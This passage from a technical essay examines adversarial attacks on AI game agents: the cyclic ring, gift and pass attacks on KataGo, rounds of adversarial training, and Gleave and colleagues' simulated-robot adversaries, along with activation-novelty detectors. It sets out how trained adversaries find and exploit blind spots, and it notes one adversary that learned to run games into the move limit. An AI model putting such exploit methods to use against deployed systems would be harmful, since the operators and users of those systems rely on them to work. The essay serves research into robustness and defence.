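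One could narrow the feature to rings that lack two eyes, are surrounded by the opponent, and have fewer liberties than the surrounding stones. Each condition would remove some false alarms, but each also requires the detector to judge whether a group will live. With all three conditions, the detector would be a second Go evaluator, checking KataGo's estimate with little reference to how familiar the position is.

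## After ring positions were added to training

If KataGo misjudges rings because they were rare in its training, adding more of them should remove the errors. Wu has been adding ring positions since late 2022, and the team behind the cyclic attack has tried three times to beat the networks trained on them.

### One game in 1,250

KataGo's main training run continues on volunteers' computers. According to Tseng and colleagues, in December 2022 Wu set 0.08% of self-play games to start from hand-written positions based on the adversary's strategy. Go players online then found other ring formations that KataGo misplayed. As Wu added those, the share rose to a few tenths of a percent.

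These numbers are small, but so was the natural rate of dangerous rings, which Wu put at under 0.1% of games. If that limit also holds for self-play, starting 0.08% of games from ring positions made games with a dangerous ring at least 1.8 times as common, and starting 0.3% that way made them at least 4 times as common.

*Early adversarial training*, a page on the attack project's website, describes how the added games also begin with the attack already under way. This probably avoids part of self-play's problem with shared mistakes, because neither copy of the network has to build a ring or plan its capture dozens of moves ahead. Once the ring is nearly out of liberties, even a copy that overrates the ring can find the capturing move, and the result of the game then contradicts the value head's estimate.

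### Old attacks fail, new ones work

The first network the team tested dates from May 2023, after five months of this training. The original adversary had won every game against the older KataGo without search, but it won 118 of 2,000 games against the May 2023 network without search.

The team then trained the adversary further against the new network, and the adversary started winning again with rings in a different place. They repeated this against networks from later in 2023 and from May 2024. The table names each adversary after the ring it builds.

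| KataGo network | Adversary | Visits | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Original | no search | 5.9% (118 of 2,000) |
| May 2023 | Side ring | 4,096 | 47% (188 of 400) |
| May 2023 | Side ring | 100,000 | 17.5% (7 of 40) |
| December 2023 | Double cut | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Double cut | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | Double cut | 4,096 | 3% |
| May 2024 | Big ring | 4,096 | 75% |
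| May 2024 | Big ring | 65,536 | 56% |

With only 40 games, the 17.5% has a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 33%.

The fall from 65% to 3% is the best evidence that examples matter. In February 2024, Wu added a small number of positions from the double-cut adversary's games to KataGo's training, and these quickly protected KataGo against it. Almost a year of ordinary training had not done so. Tseng and colleagues ran the adversary against a series of KataGo networks of the same design, going back to March 2023, and it beat all of them up to the point where Wu added the positions. This suggests that the adversary could withstand other changes to the network.

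The protection did not extend to bigger rings. The big-ring adversary needed only 293 days of further training on a V100 graphics processor, under 1% of the 41,511 used to train the network it attacked, or 9% counting the training it inherited from earlier adversaries. The team stopped training while its win rate was still rising, because games against a victim that searches heavily had come to require too much computation.

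The fix for double cuts did not create the weakness to big rings either. The big-ring adversary also beats older networks that it never trained against. At 65,536 visits, it wins 35% of its games against the December 2023 network, more than the double-cut adversary's 27%. KataGo evidently had both weaknesses in December 2023, and the double-cut adversary had learned to exploit one of them.

Pelrine found the same when he copied the attacks by hand. He needed more than 20 attempts to beat the December 2023 network at 512 visits with a double cut, but only three to beat it at 4,096 visits with a big ring, according to *Positional adversarial training*, another page on the project's website.

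### Nine rounds of attack and defence

A few tenths of a percent may be too little. Tseng and colleagues therefore ran their own training with far more exposure to the attack, starting from the network that the original adversary had beaten. In each of nine rounds, the victim played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. When the victim's results stopped improving, the team froze it and trained the adversary to beat it.

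The victim learned only from its own moves in games against the adversary, so those games supplied about a tenth of the new training data. That was still a large change for a network that had rarely encountered dangerous rings.

In each round of defence, the victim, playing with 256 visits, soon won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it was training on, though it rarely reached 100%. It also kept beating the adversaries from all earlier rounds, probably because its training data still included the old games.

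The ninth adversary nevertheless beat the ninth victim in 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Training this adversary, including the training it inherited, took 26% as much computing as training the victim. The defence also weakened the victim's ordinary play. With 4,096 visits each, the original network won 66% of its games against the ninth victim.

An adversary that has been through all nine rounds could owe its success to that long history, so the team also attacked the final victim with two adversaries that had never met the intermediate ones:

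- One started from the early version of the original adversary that attacked large groups before it discovered rings. It found its own way to a ring attack and won 81% of games at 512 visits, with under 5% of the computing that had gone into the victim. At 4,096 visits it won only 4%.
- The other started from the finished original adversary. It won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096.

These two results are more encouraging for the defence than the ninth adversary's. The two attacks did not carry over to high visits, whereas the original adversary's success against the undefended network had done so rapidly. But the ninth adversary had also trained against at most 512 visits, and its attack still worked against a search over a hundred times as large. The team could not predict which training runs would produce an attack that carried over, so these two failures are weak evidence that the victim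 is safe at high visits.

Finding attacks took far more compute than training against them. Over the nine rounds, the adversaries took 5,114 V100-days to train and the victims 282, a ratio of about 18 to 1. If a network had 100 separate weaknesses of this kind (a number invented for illustration) and each round removed one, removing them all would take about 60,000 V100-days at the average for these rounds. That is roughly one and a half times the compute used to train the May 2024 KataGo network.

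### How the rings differ

All the successful adversaries mentioned so far win by capturing a ring, but the rings are not alike.

| Adversary | What is distinctive about its attack |
|---|---|
| Original | Ring usually in a corner |
| Side ring | Ring in the middle of one side |
| Double cut | Nearly always the same shape inside the ring, with two cuts in it |
| Big ring | A larger, oblong ring |
| Round 1 | A small living group inside, and a ring with an eye |
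| Round 2 | A very large group inside |
| Rounds 4 to 6 | A small group inside, on the edge of territory that the victim invades |
| Rounds 7 and 8 | One to three kos inside |
| Round 9 | A small diamond inside a square ring |
| Started from the early version | An elongated ring held together by *bamboo joints* |

A bamboo joint consists of two pairs of stones with a one-point gap between the pairs. It is normally a reliable connection, because if the opponent plays at one of the two empty points, the owner plays at the other. The adversary gets the victim to build a ring with several of these joints, surrounds it, and then threatens to split one. When the victim connects, it fills the ring's last spare liberty, and the adversary captures the whole ring. Throughout, the adversary leaves many of its own stones one move from capture, and the victim could have saved itself by taking some of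 them.

The big-ring attack sets up its capture further in advance. In one game at 65,536 visits, the May 2024 network itself closes the ring at move 198. According to *Positional adversarial training*, that move makes the loss of the ring unavoidable, although the adversary does not capture it until move 233.

Tseng and colleagues say a human player can defend against the big ring, the round 9 ring and the ring that beat the transformer in the same way, by capturing the group inside before the opponent captures the ring. This is easy because the inner group has few liberties and no way to gain more. They add that someone who knows how to beat one of the nine rounds' attacks would almost certainly know how to beat them all.

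They turn this into a standard for judging programs, called *human robustness*. An observer who knows everything about the game may hand some of the program's decisions to a person of ordinary skill. The program fails if that person would consistently and deliberately get a much better result, without hindsight. The standard includes the observer because people can't be expected to know when a superhuman program is about to blunder. All the defended networks fail, because an amateur would find the right defence nearly every time.

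A person who understands what a ring is can therefore recognize one with a new size, location or interior without further training. The defended networks seem to have learned one or more narrower concepts.

### Are rings familiar now?

One can read these results as refuting the idea that rarity makes the networks vulnerable to rings, since rings are no longer rare in training and the networks still lose to them. The nine-round experiment best supports this reading, because its victim faced ring attacks constantly.

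The other reading is that "ring" is too broad a category. A network may have trained on thousands of rings in corners but never on a large oblong one in the centre with a particular group inside. The new rings would then be out of distribution under a description with a finer *grain*, meaning one that sorts positions into narrower classes.

Wu's view supports this second reading. He argues that there are combinatorially many kinds of ring fight. The ring can be long or short, with a large eye, a small eye or none. Its links can be solid or loose. The group inside can be alive, dead or unsettled. The ring may be racing an outside group for liberties, trying to make eyes, or both, and each group has its own number of liberties. An adversary finds, more or less by accident, one or two kinds that the network misjudges, and has little incentive to look for others.

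By a rough count, there are too many kinds of ring position for training to cover quickly. Three sizes of ring, three types of eye, two types of link, three states of the inner group and three types of race give 162 combinations. If the ring, the inner group and the outside group can each have from one to ten liberties, there are 162,000. In one week in the spring of 2026, KataGo volunteers uploaded 314,152 training games. If 0.3% of games still start from ring positions, that is about 940 a week, or 49,000 a year, so the starting positions would take more than three years to cover each kind once. A single game passes through several kinds as liberties fill up, which helps, but a network seldom learns a fight from one example.

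This argument is incomplete, however, because fights between large groups that do not form rings are just as varied, and KataGo has not seen all of those either. It usually plays them well because what it learns from one carries over to another. Wu recognises this and argues that ordinary fights are common enough for self-play to explore them decently, but that too little of what the network learns from them carries over to rings. On this account, the weakness comes partly from the training data and partly from how this kind of network generalises.

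### What the results can tell us

Training on one kind of ring repaired that kind and left others broken, as the finer-grain reading predicts. But the adversary's training guarantees much of this pattern, even if novelty has nothing to do with the errors. An adversary that keeps training against a fixed victim learns to reach positions where the victim still makes mistakes. If the victim has learned to handle the old rings, any ring attack that still wins must differ from them in some way, and so will look new.

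A network that kept misjudging the kind of ring it had trained on would count against the finer-grain reading, and the ninth round comes close to providing one. Throughout that round, the victim won about 97% of its training games against the eighth adversary when it used 300 visits. With only 8 visits, it won 49% at first and 74% by the end, after 71 million steps of training with this same opponent. The eighth adversary is a poor player that relies on capturing rings, so a network that judged those rings soundly should beat it nearly every time, even with little search.

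These losses suggest, but do not prove, that familiarity with ring positions does not fully fix the problem. A victim that searches less also plays differently, and may reach rings that never came up in training at 300 visits. Settling the question would require checking the network's estimates on ring positions taken directly from the training games.

The May 2023 network, by contrast, beat the original adversary in 94% of games without search, so its policy head must have learned to avoid most of the old trap. For that kind of attack, a modest number of training examples had most of the effect that the rarity explanation predicts.

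The evidence therefore fits a mixture of the two readings better than either alone. Scarcity explains why a repair works on the rings Wu adds but carries over poorly to others. It doesn't explain why the nine-round victim still needed search to handle an opponent it had played in nearly a fifth of its latest games.

### When the finer grain explains nothing

The finer-grain reading can also become impossible to refute. Suppose a description $g$ is finer than $f$, in the sense that any two boards with the same $g$ also have the same $f$. Then

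$$p_g(s) \le p_f(s)$$

for every position $s$. Adding detail to a description can never make a position more common. If 0.3% of games contained a ring, a tenth of those rings were on the side of the board, and a tenth of those had a certain interior, that class would appear in 0.003% of games.

Whenever a network fails on a middle-game board, someone can describe the board in a way that makes it rare, if necessary by specifying the exact position. If they choose the description after seeing the failure, "KataGo failed because the ring was out of distribution" gives no more information than "KataGo failed on this ring".

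The history of the attacks shows how tempting this is. After May 2023, the natural description to add was the ring's location, since the attack had moved from the corner to the side. The double-cut adversary then made the shape inside the ring look important, and the big-ring adversary did the same for size. Each property distinguishes the new attack from earlier ones, but someone who had focused on location in May 2023 would have had no reason to predict the trouble with double cuts or size.

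Wu's list avoids some of this because it comes from general knowledge of what matters in a Go fight and applies to groups of every shape. But it does not specify which kinds of ring a given network will misjudge, or how many examples of each kind would be enough. Unless it specifies at least one of these, it is compatible with almost any result.

### An independent test

In a fair test, researchers would decide how to describe the rings before looking for errors. They could use the properties in the rough count above, perhaps adding the ring's location, and then count how often each kind of ring occurs in KataGo's archived training games.

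The test positions would have to come from a source other than an attack. One could generate rings of every kind at random and keep those that an expert or a complete search can evaluate correctly. The test must include living rings, because otherwise a network that had only learned to evaluate every ring as dead would get a perfect score, even though it would go on to abandon safe rings.

Each ring would also need a partner of the same rarity that is not a ring. Suppose a network misjudges 20% of rings whose kind occurs ten times in training and 2% of those whose kind occurs a thousand times. If the figures for open groups are also 20% and 2%, rarity is enough to explain the errors. If the network misjudges only 2% of open groups in both cases, rarity matters for rings but something about rings makes it matter more. And if the figure for rings stays near 20% even at a thousand occurrences,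 the weakness survives familiarity at the chosen grain. (All these percentages are invented.)

Comparing existing positions would still be inconclusive, because rare kinds of ring may also be harder. The cleaner method is to train several copies of one network on different selections of rings. For example, one copy might be trained without rings on the side of the board, and another without large ones. If each copy fails mainly on the kind left out of its training, and its errors grow with the distance from the nearest kind included, then the next weakness could be predicted from the training data alone. "Out of distribution" would then be an explanation, because the prediction would come before the failure.

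The team's closest experiments to this involve the February 2024 change, which added double cuts to training shortly before the big-ring attack. At 65,536 visits, the big-ring adversary won 35% of games against the network from before the change and 56% against a later one. But the adversary had trained against the later network, so we cannot tell from these results whether training on double cuts helped against big rings, hurt, or made no difference.

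### KataGo in 2026

KataGo has changed considerably since these tests. The May 2024 network was the last and strongest of its size when the team chose it, but KataGo had already begun releasing a larger, stronger series that the team did not attack. In April 2026, KataGo added a still larger convolutional network to its self-play. On 25 August 2026, the project announced the first transformer networks in its main run and said self-play would soon switch to them. Three weeks later, it reported that training was going well but that the transformers were probably weaker than they should be because of training problems.

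KataGo's *Extra Networks*, a page about specially trained versions of the program, says that training to fix blind spots and misevaluations was still going on in 2025. It also warns that a very small network with six blocks may be unusually weak in fights involving very large groups, "more than neural nets in Go already are". The page does not single out rings, but it confirms that large groups remained a general weak point.

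Training on ring positions does not appear in the project's public update log up to April 2026, not even in December 2022, when Wu introduced it. Its absence from later entries therefore does not mean that he stopped.

The switch to transformers alone is no reason to expect the vulnerability to disappear, because the transformer trained by Tseng and colleagues also lost to a ring attack. That program was much weaker than KataGo and had no ring positions added to its training, so KataGo's transformers could well do better. KataGo learned to beat the original adversary years ago, so a useful test would train a new adversary against the current networks. The big-ring attack suggests that this need not take much compute compared with training KataGo itself.

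## Two attacks that turn on a rule: the gift attack and the pass attack

KataGo's December 2023 network, which still lost to cyclic adversaries, also has a weakness that doesn't involve rings. Tseng and colleagues found it by further training a version of the original adversary, from before it learned the cyclic attack, against this network. The resulting gift attack gets KataGo to give away two stones, then benefits from a rule that stops KataGo from taking one back. The older pass attack gets KataGo to end the game too early and benefits from the way computers count the score.

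### The superko rule

The ban on immediate recapture in a ko doesn't prevent longer cycles, so most rule sets add a *superko* rule, which forbids recreating any earlier board position from the same game. *Positional* superko applies this ban regardless of who moves next, while *situational* superko applies it only if the same player would also be next to move. *Superko in KGS Computer Go Tournaments* lists further versions and notes that passing is legal under all of them.

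Go players call one of these longer cycles *sending two, returning one*. The invented example below shows part of the bottom edge of a board, with X for Black and O for White. Black's group has one eye elsewhere and needs a second to live, and White's stones on the right are safe.

```
1. Start     2. White gives   3. Black captures   4. White retakes
X X X O O    X X X O O        X X X O O           X X X O O
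X . O . O    X O O . O        X . . X O           X . O . O
```

On board 1, White has nothing to fear. If Black plays in the left gap, White fills the right one, and Black gets no eye. But White plays in the left gap, which leaves two white stones with a single liberty, and Black captures both. White now wants to capture the black stone on the right, but doing so would restore board 1 exactly, so positional superko forbids it. White has to play elsewhere, and Black completes an eye:

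```
X X X O O
X . X X O
```

Black's group, which had been dead, now has two eyes and lives. The gift was pointless, since even a legal recapture would only have restored the position before the gift.

White can escape the ban by first making a threat elsewhere that Black has to answer. The threat and the answer add stones to the board, so the recapture no longer recreates an earlier position. Even without a threat, the recapture is legal under situational superko, because White was next to move on board 1 and Black would be next to move on board 4.

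### A game with two gifts

*Positional adversarial training* describes a game in which the adversary plays Black against KataGo with 512 visits. The first hundred moves look fairly normal, although Black plays poorly enough that KataGo estimates its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. Black then invades White's territory several times, notably at moves 117 and 127, with stones that White should eventually capture.

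KataGo first offers two stones at move 206. The gift is harmless then, and KataGo repeats it several times, in the same place and on the left side. It becomes dangerous at move 263, when Black makes an eye at the top and needs only one more to save the group. KataGo offers two stones again at move 344. Black captures them at 345, superko forbids the recapture, and Black makes the second eye at 347. White still seems to be ahead, but KataGo makes the same mistake on the left at move 366, and Black wins by 10.5 points.

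The adversary wins 91% of its games against this network at 512 visits, and its training took about 6% as much computing as the network's. Its win rate falls sharply once KataGo uses more than 1,024 visits. The adversary's slightly larger search, at 600 visits, doesn't explain its wins at 512. When Tseng and colleagues cut the searches of this adversary and two others that also fail against deeper search to 64 visits, the three still won between 55% and 91% of their games.

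Pelrine also beat the network by hand, but only when it played without search. He set up three places where KataGo might offer a gift, and kept his other groups solid so that KataGo would have few threats it could use to get around superko. When KataGo offered two stones at move 177, he declined them because KataGo had a threat to capture four stones nearby. Gifts at moves 193 and 215 each brought a dead group back to life, and KataGo resigned soon afterwards.

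His attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed because KataGo never offered the gift. Tseng and colleagues suggest that the attack works only if KataGo searches the area enough to consider the gift worth playing, but not enough to find the disaster a few moves later. A ring attack is easier to hide from search, because the attacker can delay the capture until many moves after the decisive mistake.

### Identical stones, different results

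Wu found that the network's raw predictions in these positions don't change when the superko rule changes. He describes the error as a blind spot of two or three moves in both the policy and value heads. Because the blind spot is short, search corrects it more easily than it corrects the errors about rings.

According to Wu, the choice of superko rule makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions. The gift shape and others like it are reasonably common in real games, but they usually arise from a different order of moves that makes them harmless. His best guess is that the network has learned that the shape is safe and still treats it as safe in the rare case where superko reverses the result.

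A small change to the invented example shows how the order can matter. Suppose White's first stone was one point further left:

```
1. Start     2. White adds    3. Black captures   4. White retakes
X X X O O    X X X O O        X X X O O           X X X O O
X O . . O    X O O . O        X . . X O           X . O . O
```

Boards 2 and 3 are the same as before, but board 4 is new, so White may retake and Black's group stays dead. Adding the second stone is even a good move, because otherwise Black could capture the first one and make an eye. KataGo may have learned to give up two stones from positions like this, where doing so is correct.

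If the game depends on Black's group, White wins from board 3 after the second order of moves and loses after the first (unless White has a good enough threat elsewhere). An estimate that uses only the stones must be the same in both cases, so it must be wrong by at least one half in one of them. To minimise its average loss, such an estimate would equal the share of training games with this board that White won:

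$$\hat v(b)=\Pr(\text{White wins}\mid b),$$

where $b$ is the arrangement of stones. If superko reversed the result in one case in a thousand (an invented figure), the best estimate would be 0.999, and the error in the exceptional case would also be 0.999.

Training would do little to correct this. Taking superko into account would reduce the average loss on these boards by at most

$$-0.999\ln 0.999-0.001\ln 0.001\approx0.0079.$$

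If one training position in a hundred contained such a shape, the gain over the whole training set would be only about 0.00008.

KataGo's network could in principle do better, because its inputs include recent moves, the rule set and a marker on any point where superko forbids a move. But the marker appears too late to help the network avoid the gift. On board 1 every relevant move is still legal, and the ban takes effect only on board 3, after Black has captured. The policy head would have to predict the ban from board 1, whereas a search can reach board 3 in two moves and Black's completed eye in two more.

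The positions in the gift attack are clearly misjudged, but whether they are rare depends on whether one counts the local shape alone or the whole situation. The local shape is fairly common, but the combination of that shape, this order of moves, positional superko and a group that needs one more eye must be much rarer. Nobody has reported how often that combination occurs in training or how a novelty measure scores it.

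The move history and the superko rule determine which moves are legal, so a complete description of a Go position has to include them whether or not an attack exploits them. The ring's location and size, by contrast, are details that people singled out to explain the failures after seeing the attacks.

In February 2024 Wu added positions from the gift attack to KataGo's training, along with the double-cut positions. The gift adversary then won none of 200 games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits. Wu also found that older KataGo networks misjudge the gift positions, yet the adversary won no games against the network that the original cyclic attack targeted, even at 4 visits. A network can therefore misjudge these positions without being vulnerable to this adversary, which has to steer the game to the right position and get the network to offer the stones.

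### How a computer counts the score

The pass attack depends on how the game is scored after both players pass. Under the Tromp–Taylor rules, as a University of Alberta page on Go programming explains, a player scores one point for each of their stones on the board and one for each empty point that connects only to their stones. Nobody decides which stones are dead, so a single black stone left in a large white area can stop White from scoring any of the empty points there, because they connect to both colours.

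Suppose Black has 20 stones around 30 empty points in a corner, and six more stones scattered across the rest of the board. White has 45 stones and surrounds the other 260 empty points, but each of those points also connects to a stray black stone.

| | Black | White, including 6.5 points for moving second |
|---|---|---|
| Count the board as it stands | 20 + 30 + 6 = 56 | 45 + 6.5 = 51.5 |
| Remove the six dead stones first | 20 + 30 = 50 | 45 + 260 + 6 + 6.5 = 317.5 |

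If both players pass now, Black wins by 4.5 points under the first count and loses by 267.5 under the second. White can avoid losing under the first count by playing on and capturing the stray stones. The extra moves don't lower White's score, because a white stone in White's territory is worth the same as the empty point it fills.

Wang and colleagues used a slightly more lenient version of these rules. Before counting, it removes enemy stones from any territory that the owner could keep even if they passed every turn for the rest of the game. In the pass attack, KataGo ends the game before its territory is that secure.

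The pass attack's adversary claims one corner and leaves stones in KataGo's much larger area. KataGo passes, the adversary passes too, and the adversary wins when the score is counted. The adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo without search. Training it took about 20 days on a single V100 graphics processor, 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo.

In a separate sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last move in every game, it estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%. On average it predicted a win by 134.5 points, but it was one move away from losing by an average of 86 points. The adversary's network estimated the adversary's chance of winning at 98.6%, close to its actual win rate of 98.8%, so a network can learn to evaluate these positions correctly.

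Even a little search protects KataGo from the pass attack. At 8 visits, the adversary's win rate fell to 15%, or 88% if the adversary also simulated KataGo's search. At 16 visits, the win rate was 8% even with that simulation, and from 32 visits on, the attack stopped working. Search helps because two passes in a row end the game, so when the search reaches them it uses the actual result instead of the value head's estimate.

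### The restriction on passing

Guarded KataGo began as a defence against this attack. It may not pass while it has legal moves outside its own secure territory. The pass adversary lost all 1,000 games against it, which confirms that the early passes had caused KataGo's defeats.

The restriction also has a weakness. In a *seki*, two opposing groups share their last liberties, and whoever plays there first loses stones. Wang and colleagues show a position where unrestricted KataGo, with 128 visits, passes and wins by 8.5 points. Restricted KataGo has to move, so it plays into the seki and loses by 25.5 points. Another adversary learned to set up such positions repeatedly, but it lost to unrestricted KataGo.

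### Is this a real mistake?

Go players have objected that KataGo wins these games under the rules people normally use. Human players usually agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting, so passing with a huge lead is reasonable. The British Go Association's *Comparison of Some Go Rules* notes that the Tromp–Taylor rules are not widely used. Some people also suspected that KataGo passes early because its developers designed or configured it to behave like a human player.

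Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo lost under rules it had trained on and was set to use. Training varied the rules and gave them to the network as an input, and the version used in the attack was at least as common as any other. Wu estimated that this version made up a few percent of the training data, or as much as 10% to 20% counting versions that differ only in ways irrelevant to the attack. KataGo has optional features for more human-like play, including one that encourages friendly passes, but Wang's team had turned them off.

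This reply shows that KataGo's estimate was wrong under the rules in force. The objection still limits what we can conclude from the attack, because KataGo may have evaluated every group correctly and failed only to account for the need to finish capturing the dead ones. The ring and gift attacks differ because they change which stones live.

Tseng and colleagues rejected one way of exploiting the scoring. During training, the gift adversary learned to prolong games with kos until they reached the move limit, at which point the program would score the unfinished board. Because this score might differ from the result of a completed game, the team began counting such games as losses for the adversary. In the pass attack, by contrast, the game ends normally, with two passes.

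### What a description would have to include

Neither team scored these positions with a novelty measure. The table gives the most likely results, judging from the games and the rules.

| Description | Gift attack | Pass attack |
|---|---|---|
| Stones alone | Probably ordinary near the gift, since the shape is fairly common | Probably unusual, with one player in a corner and stray stones elsewhere |
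| Stones and recent moves | Shows the order of the two stones, though harmless gifts may look the same | Adds little until KataGo passes unusually early |
| Stones, history and rules | Can show that superko will forbid the recapture | Can show that passing loses under this method of scoring |

Wang and colleagues suggest that KataGo misjudges the pass positions because they are very different from its self-play games. Their experiments with simple programs offer some support for this. The one that plays randomly near the edge won 45% of its games as White against unguarded KataGo without search, usually because of the points White gets for moving second. Strange-looking boards can therefore lead KataGo to make mistakes when it is free to pass.

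But whether passing is a mistake depends on the rules as well as the stones. KataGo's prediction of a large win would be right if the players removed the dead stones, and a novelty measure that leaves out the rules would give the board the same score whether or not they did. Even adding the name of the rule set would help little if the measure scored it separately, because these rules were common in training. The measure would have to detect the unusual combination of these rules with an early pass.

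A detector for large closed rings would miss both attacks, since neither needs such a ring. The gift attack creates a small eye, and in the pass attack KataGo doesn't have to lose a group. A more general detector of unusual shapes might flag the pass positions, but no detector that examines only the stones could distinguish the harmless and harmful versions of board 3.

An alarm based on KataGo's superko marker would produce many false alarms, because ordinary kos also involve forbidden recaptures. In the gift attack, it would go off only after KataGo had given up the stones. Checking the rules directly would work better. Before passing, a program can count the score as if the game ended there. Before giving up two stones, it can check whether taking one back would repeat an earlier board.

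## Simulated robots: opponents that produce unusual activations

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained adversaries against fixed victims in simulated robotics and measured how unusual the victims' internal activations were. The later Go attack used the same training approach, but this measurement is missing for the Go attacks.

### Winning from the floor

The robots are jointed bodies in a physics simulator, and they compete in pairs. In *You Shall Not Pass*, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. In *Kick and Defend*, one robot takes a penalty kick and the other keeps goal. In *Sumo Humans*, the first robot to fall loses. Each robot receives the positions, velocities and contact forces of its own joints, plus the positions of its opponent's joints. The adversary can influence this input only by moving its own body, so it can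 produce only states that a legal opponent can reach.

The victims had trained by self-play for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents. Each adversary trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3% as many. Its reward depended only on whether it won, and it had no access to the victim's weights or activations.

The adversarial blocker learns to drop to the ground in a contorted position instead of blocking, and the runner falls over without contact. The adversarial blocker wins 86% of games, while a normal blocker trained by self-play wins 47%. The adversarial goalkeeper also never stands up, and it beats the median kicker more often than the normal goalkeepers do.

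A sumo adversary would lose at once if it fell, so it kneels in a stable position in the middle of the arena. One victim falls over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the adversary wins 62% and 45% of games, fewer than the best normal opponent does.

### The blindfold test

Gleave and colleagues replaced the blocker's position in the runner's input with a fixed, typical starting position to test whether the runner loses because of what it observes.

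| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the blindfolded runner |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | at most 1% |

The blindfold makes the runner worse against a normal blocker but almost unbeatable against the adversary. The adversary's wins therefore depend on the runner observing the adversary's body.

The test does not prove that the runner falls because those observations are unusual. The blindfold removes all information about the adversary's posture, so it would also help if a particular feature of that posture made the runner stumble. To separate these explanations, we need an opponent that looks just as unusual but has not learned to exploit the runner.

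### Likelihoods and win rates

Gleave and colleagues recorded the victim's activations for 20,000 time steps against each opponent. The recorded layers of the victim's policy network have 64 units each, and there are two of them, so each time step gives a list $h$ of 128 numbers. They then fitted a *Gaussian mixture* to the activations from games against one normal opponent:

$$p(h)=\sum_{k=1}^{20} w_k\,\mathcal N(h;\mu_k,\Sigma_k).$$

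This describes the activations as 20 overlapping clouds, each with its own weight $w_k$, centre $\mu_k$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_k$. A low value of $\log p(h)$ means the activations are unlike those the normal opponent produced.

Gleave and colleagues show the log-likelihoods in a bar chart and describe their order in words. The table lists that order next to the win rates in *You Shall Not Pass*.

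| Blocker | Log-likelihood of the runner's activations | Blocker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Highest | 47% |
| Random movements | Only slightly above the adversary's | below 1% |
| Motionless | Not reported | below 1% |
| Adversary | Lowest | 86% |

The random blocker, which serves as the control, produces activations almost as unusual as the adversary's, yet the runner beats it more than 99% of the time. Unusual activations are therefore not enough to make the runner lose. An alarm with its threshold at the random blocker's level would detect the adversary, but it would also go off in games that the runner wins easily.

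The motionless blocker is a weaker control because Gleave and colleagues give no likelihood for it. It does help rule out the explanation that any body on the ground is enough to bring the runner down, because a robot that applies no force presumably collapses. The adversary's particular posture or movements must therefore matter.

In *Sumo Humans* the random and motionless opponents also win less than 1% of games. In *Kick and Defend* they win 30% to 50%, but this may be weak evidence that they confuse the kicker. A goalkeeper that stays near the goal wins whenever the kicker misses, so a kicker that often missed an unguarded goal would produce the same figures.

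In *Sumo Humans*, an opponent can also score as unusual without behaving strangely. Two normal opponents from other training runs produced activations as unlikely as those from random movements, so in this game the measure cannot distinguish a competent but unfamiliar opponent from one moving randomly. In other games, activations from other normal opponents were nearly as likely as those from new matches against the opponent used to fit the mixture.

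### What the mixture treats as familiar

These likelihoods compare each opponent with a single normal opponent, not with everything the victim met in training. The victims also trained against older versions of their opponents, the earliest of which probably moved clumsily, so random movements could have been fairly common in training and still score as unusual. If so, the runner may beat the random blocker because it has met something similar before. Gleave and colleagues did not measure how rare either kind of opponent was in training.

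The mixture may also fit its reference games too tightly. Each covariance matrix has 8,256 separate entries, but the 20,000 time steps average only about 1,000 per cloud, and neighbouring steps are similar. Gleave and colleagues checked the fit on new games against the same opponent, which would not show whether the mixture too readily rates activations against other opponents as unlikely.

The low likelihoods could partly result from losing. Once the runner starts to fall, its joints are in unusual positions, so its activations may be unusual whatever caused the fall. Falling can't explain the low likelihoods against the random blocker, because the runner nearly always wins those games, but it could explain why the likelihoods are slightly lower against the adversary. Gleave and colleagues do not report separate likelihoods for before and after a fall. A better comparison would use only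 the steps before the runner loses its balance.

The adversary did much worse when Gleave and colleagues tested the attack on *Sumo Ants*, which has the same rules but four-legged bodies. They attribute this to the adversary controlling fewer joint positions, 15 instead of 24, which allows fewer misleading combinations. But a four-legged robot may also be harder to topple, and the experiment changes both at once.

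### Retraining and less conspicuous attacks

Training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from over 85% to about 10%. A runner that trained only against the adversary lost its ability to deal with the normal blocker. The normal blocker won 57% of games against a second runner that trained against both opponents, up from about 48% before the further training.

New adversaries beat both retrained runners at least as often as the first adversary had beaten the original. They win by lying down where the runner trips over them. Gleave and colleagues find this encouraging because the retraining seems to have stopped attacks that rely only on confusion. Training KataGo on ring positions had a less encouraging result, since the next attacks included new kinds of ring. It isn't known whether the new blockers also produce unusual activations.

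An adversary rewarded only for winning is not penalised for behaving unusually. *Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (2023) describes the original attack as overt enough to detect in still images. It proposes attacks that control an agent only partly, with a budget that limits the interference and makes the attack harder to spot. The low likelihoods may therefore be specific to the original attack rather than typical of attacks on robots. One could test this by penalising an adversary for producing unlikely activations and measuring how often it still wins.

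### Tests with faults instead of opponents

The robots' victims are *reinforcement learning* agents, which learned from rewards for their actions. Most tests of novelty detectors for such agents introduce faults or new surroundings. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compared eight detectors on *LunarLander*, a simulation in which an agent lands a spacecraft using its position, speed, tilt and leg contacts. They fitted each detector to 30 normal flights, then introduced nine kinds of fault a third of the way through other flights.

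The table shows the best AUROC that any detector reached for each fault (0.5 is chance). The last column gives that detector's false alarm rate at a threshold that catches 95% of the faulty time steps.

| Fault | Best AUROC | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Random sensor noise | 0.999 | 0% |
| Some readings shuffled in time | 0.999 | 0% |
| Sensors dropping out | 0.998 | 0% |
| All readings shifted and more variable | 0.997 | 0.6% |
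| Movements suddenly larger than normal | 0.927 | 17% |
| Engine control sticking | 0.919 | 51% |
| Movements gradually becoming larger | 0.869 | 49% |
| Readings arriving late | 0.697 | 85% |
| Movements larger only when the main engine fires | 0.636 | 88% |

Late readings are the closest parallel to a ring made of ordinary local patterns. Each reading describes a normal state of the spacecraft and is wrong only because it is out of date, so a detector that examines one state at a time cannot recognise the error.

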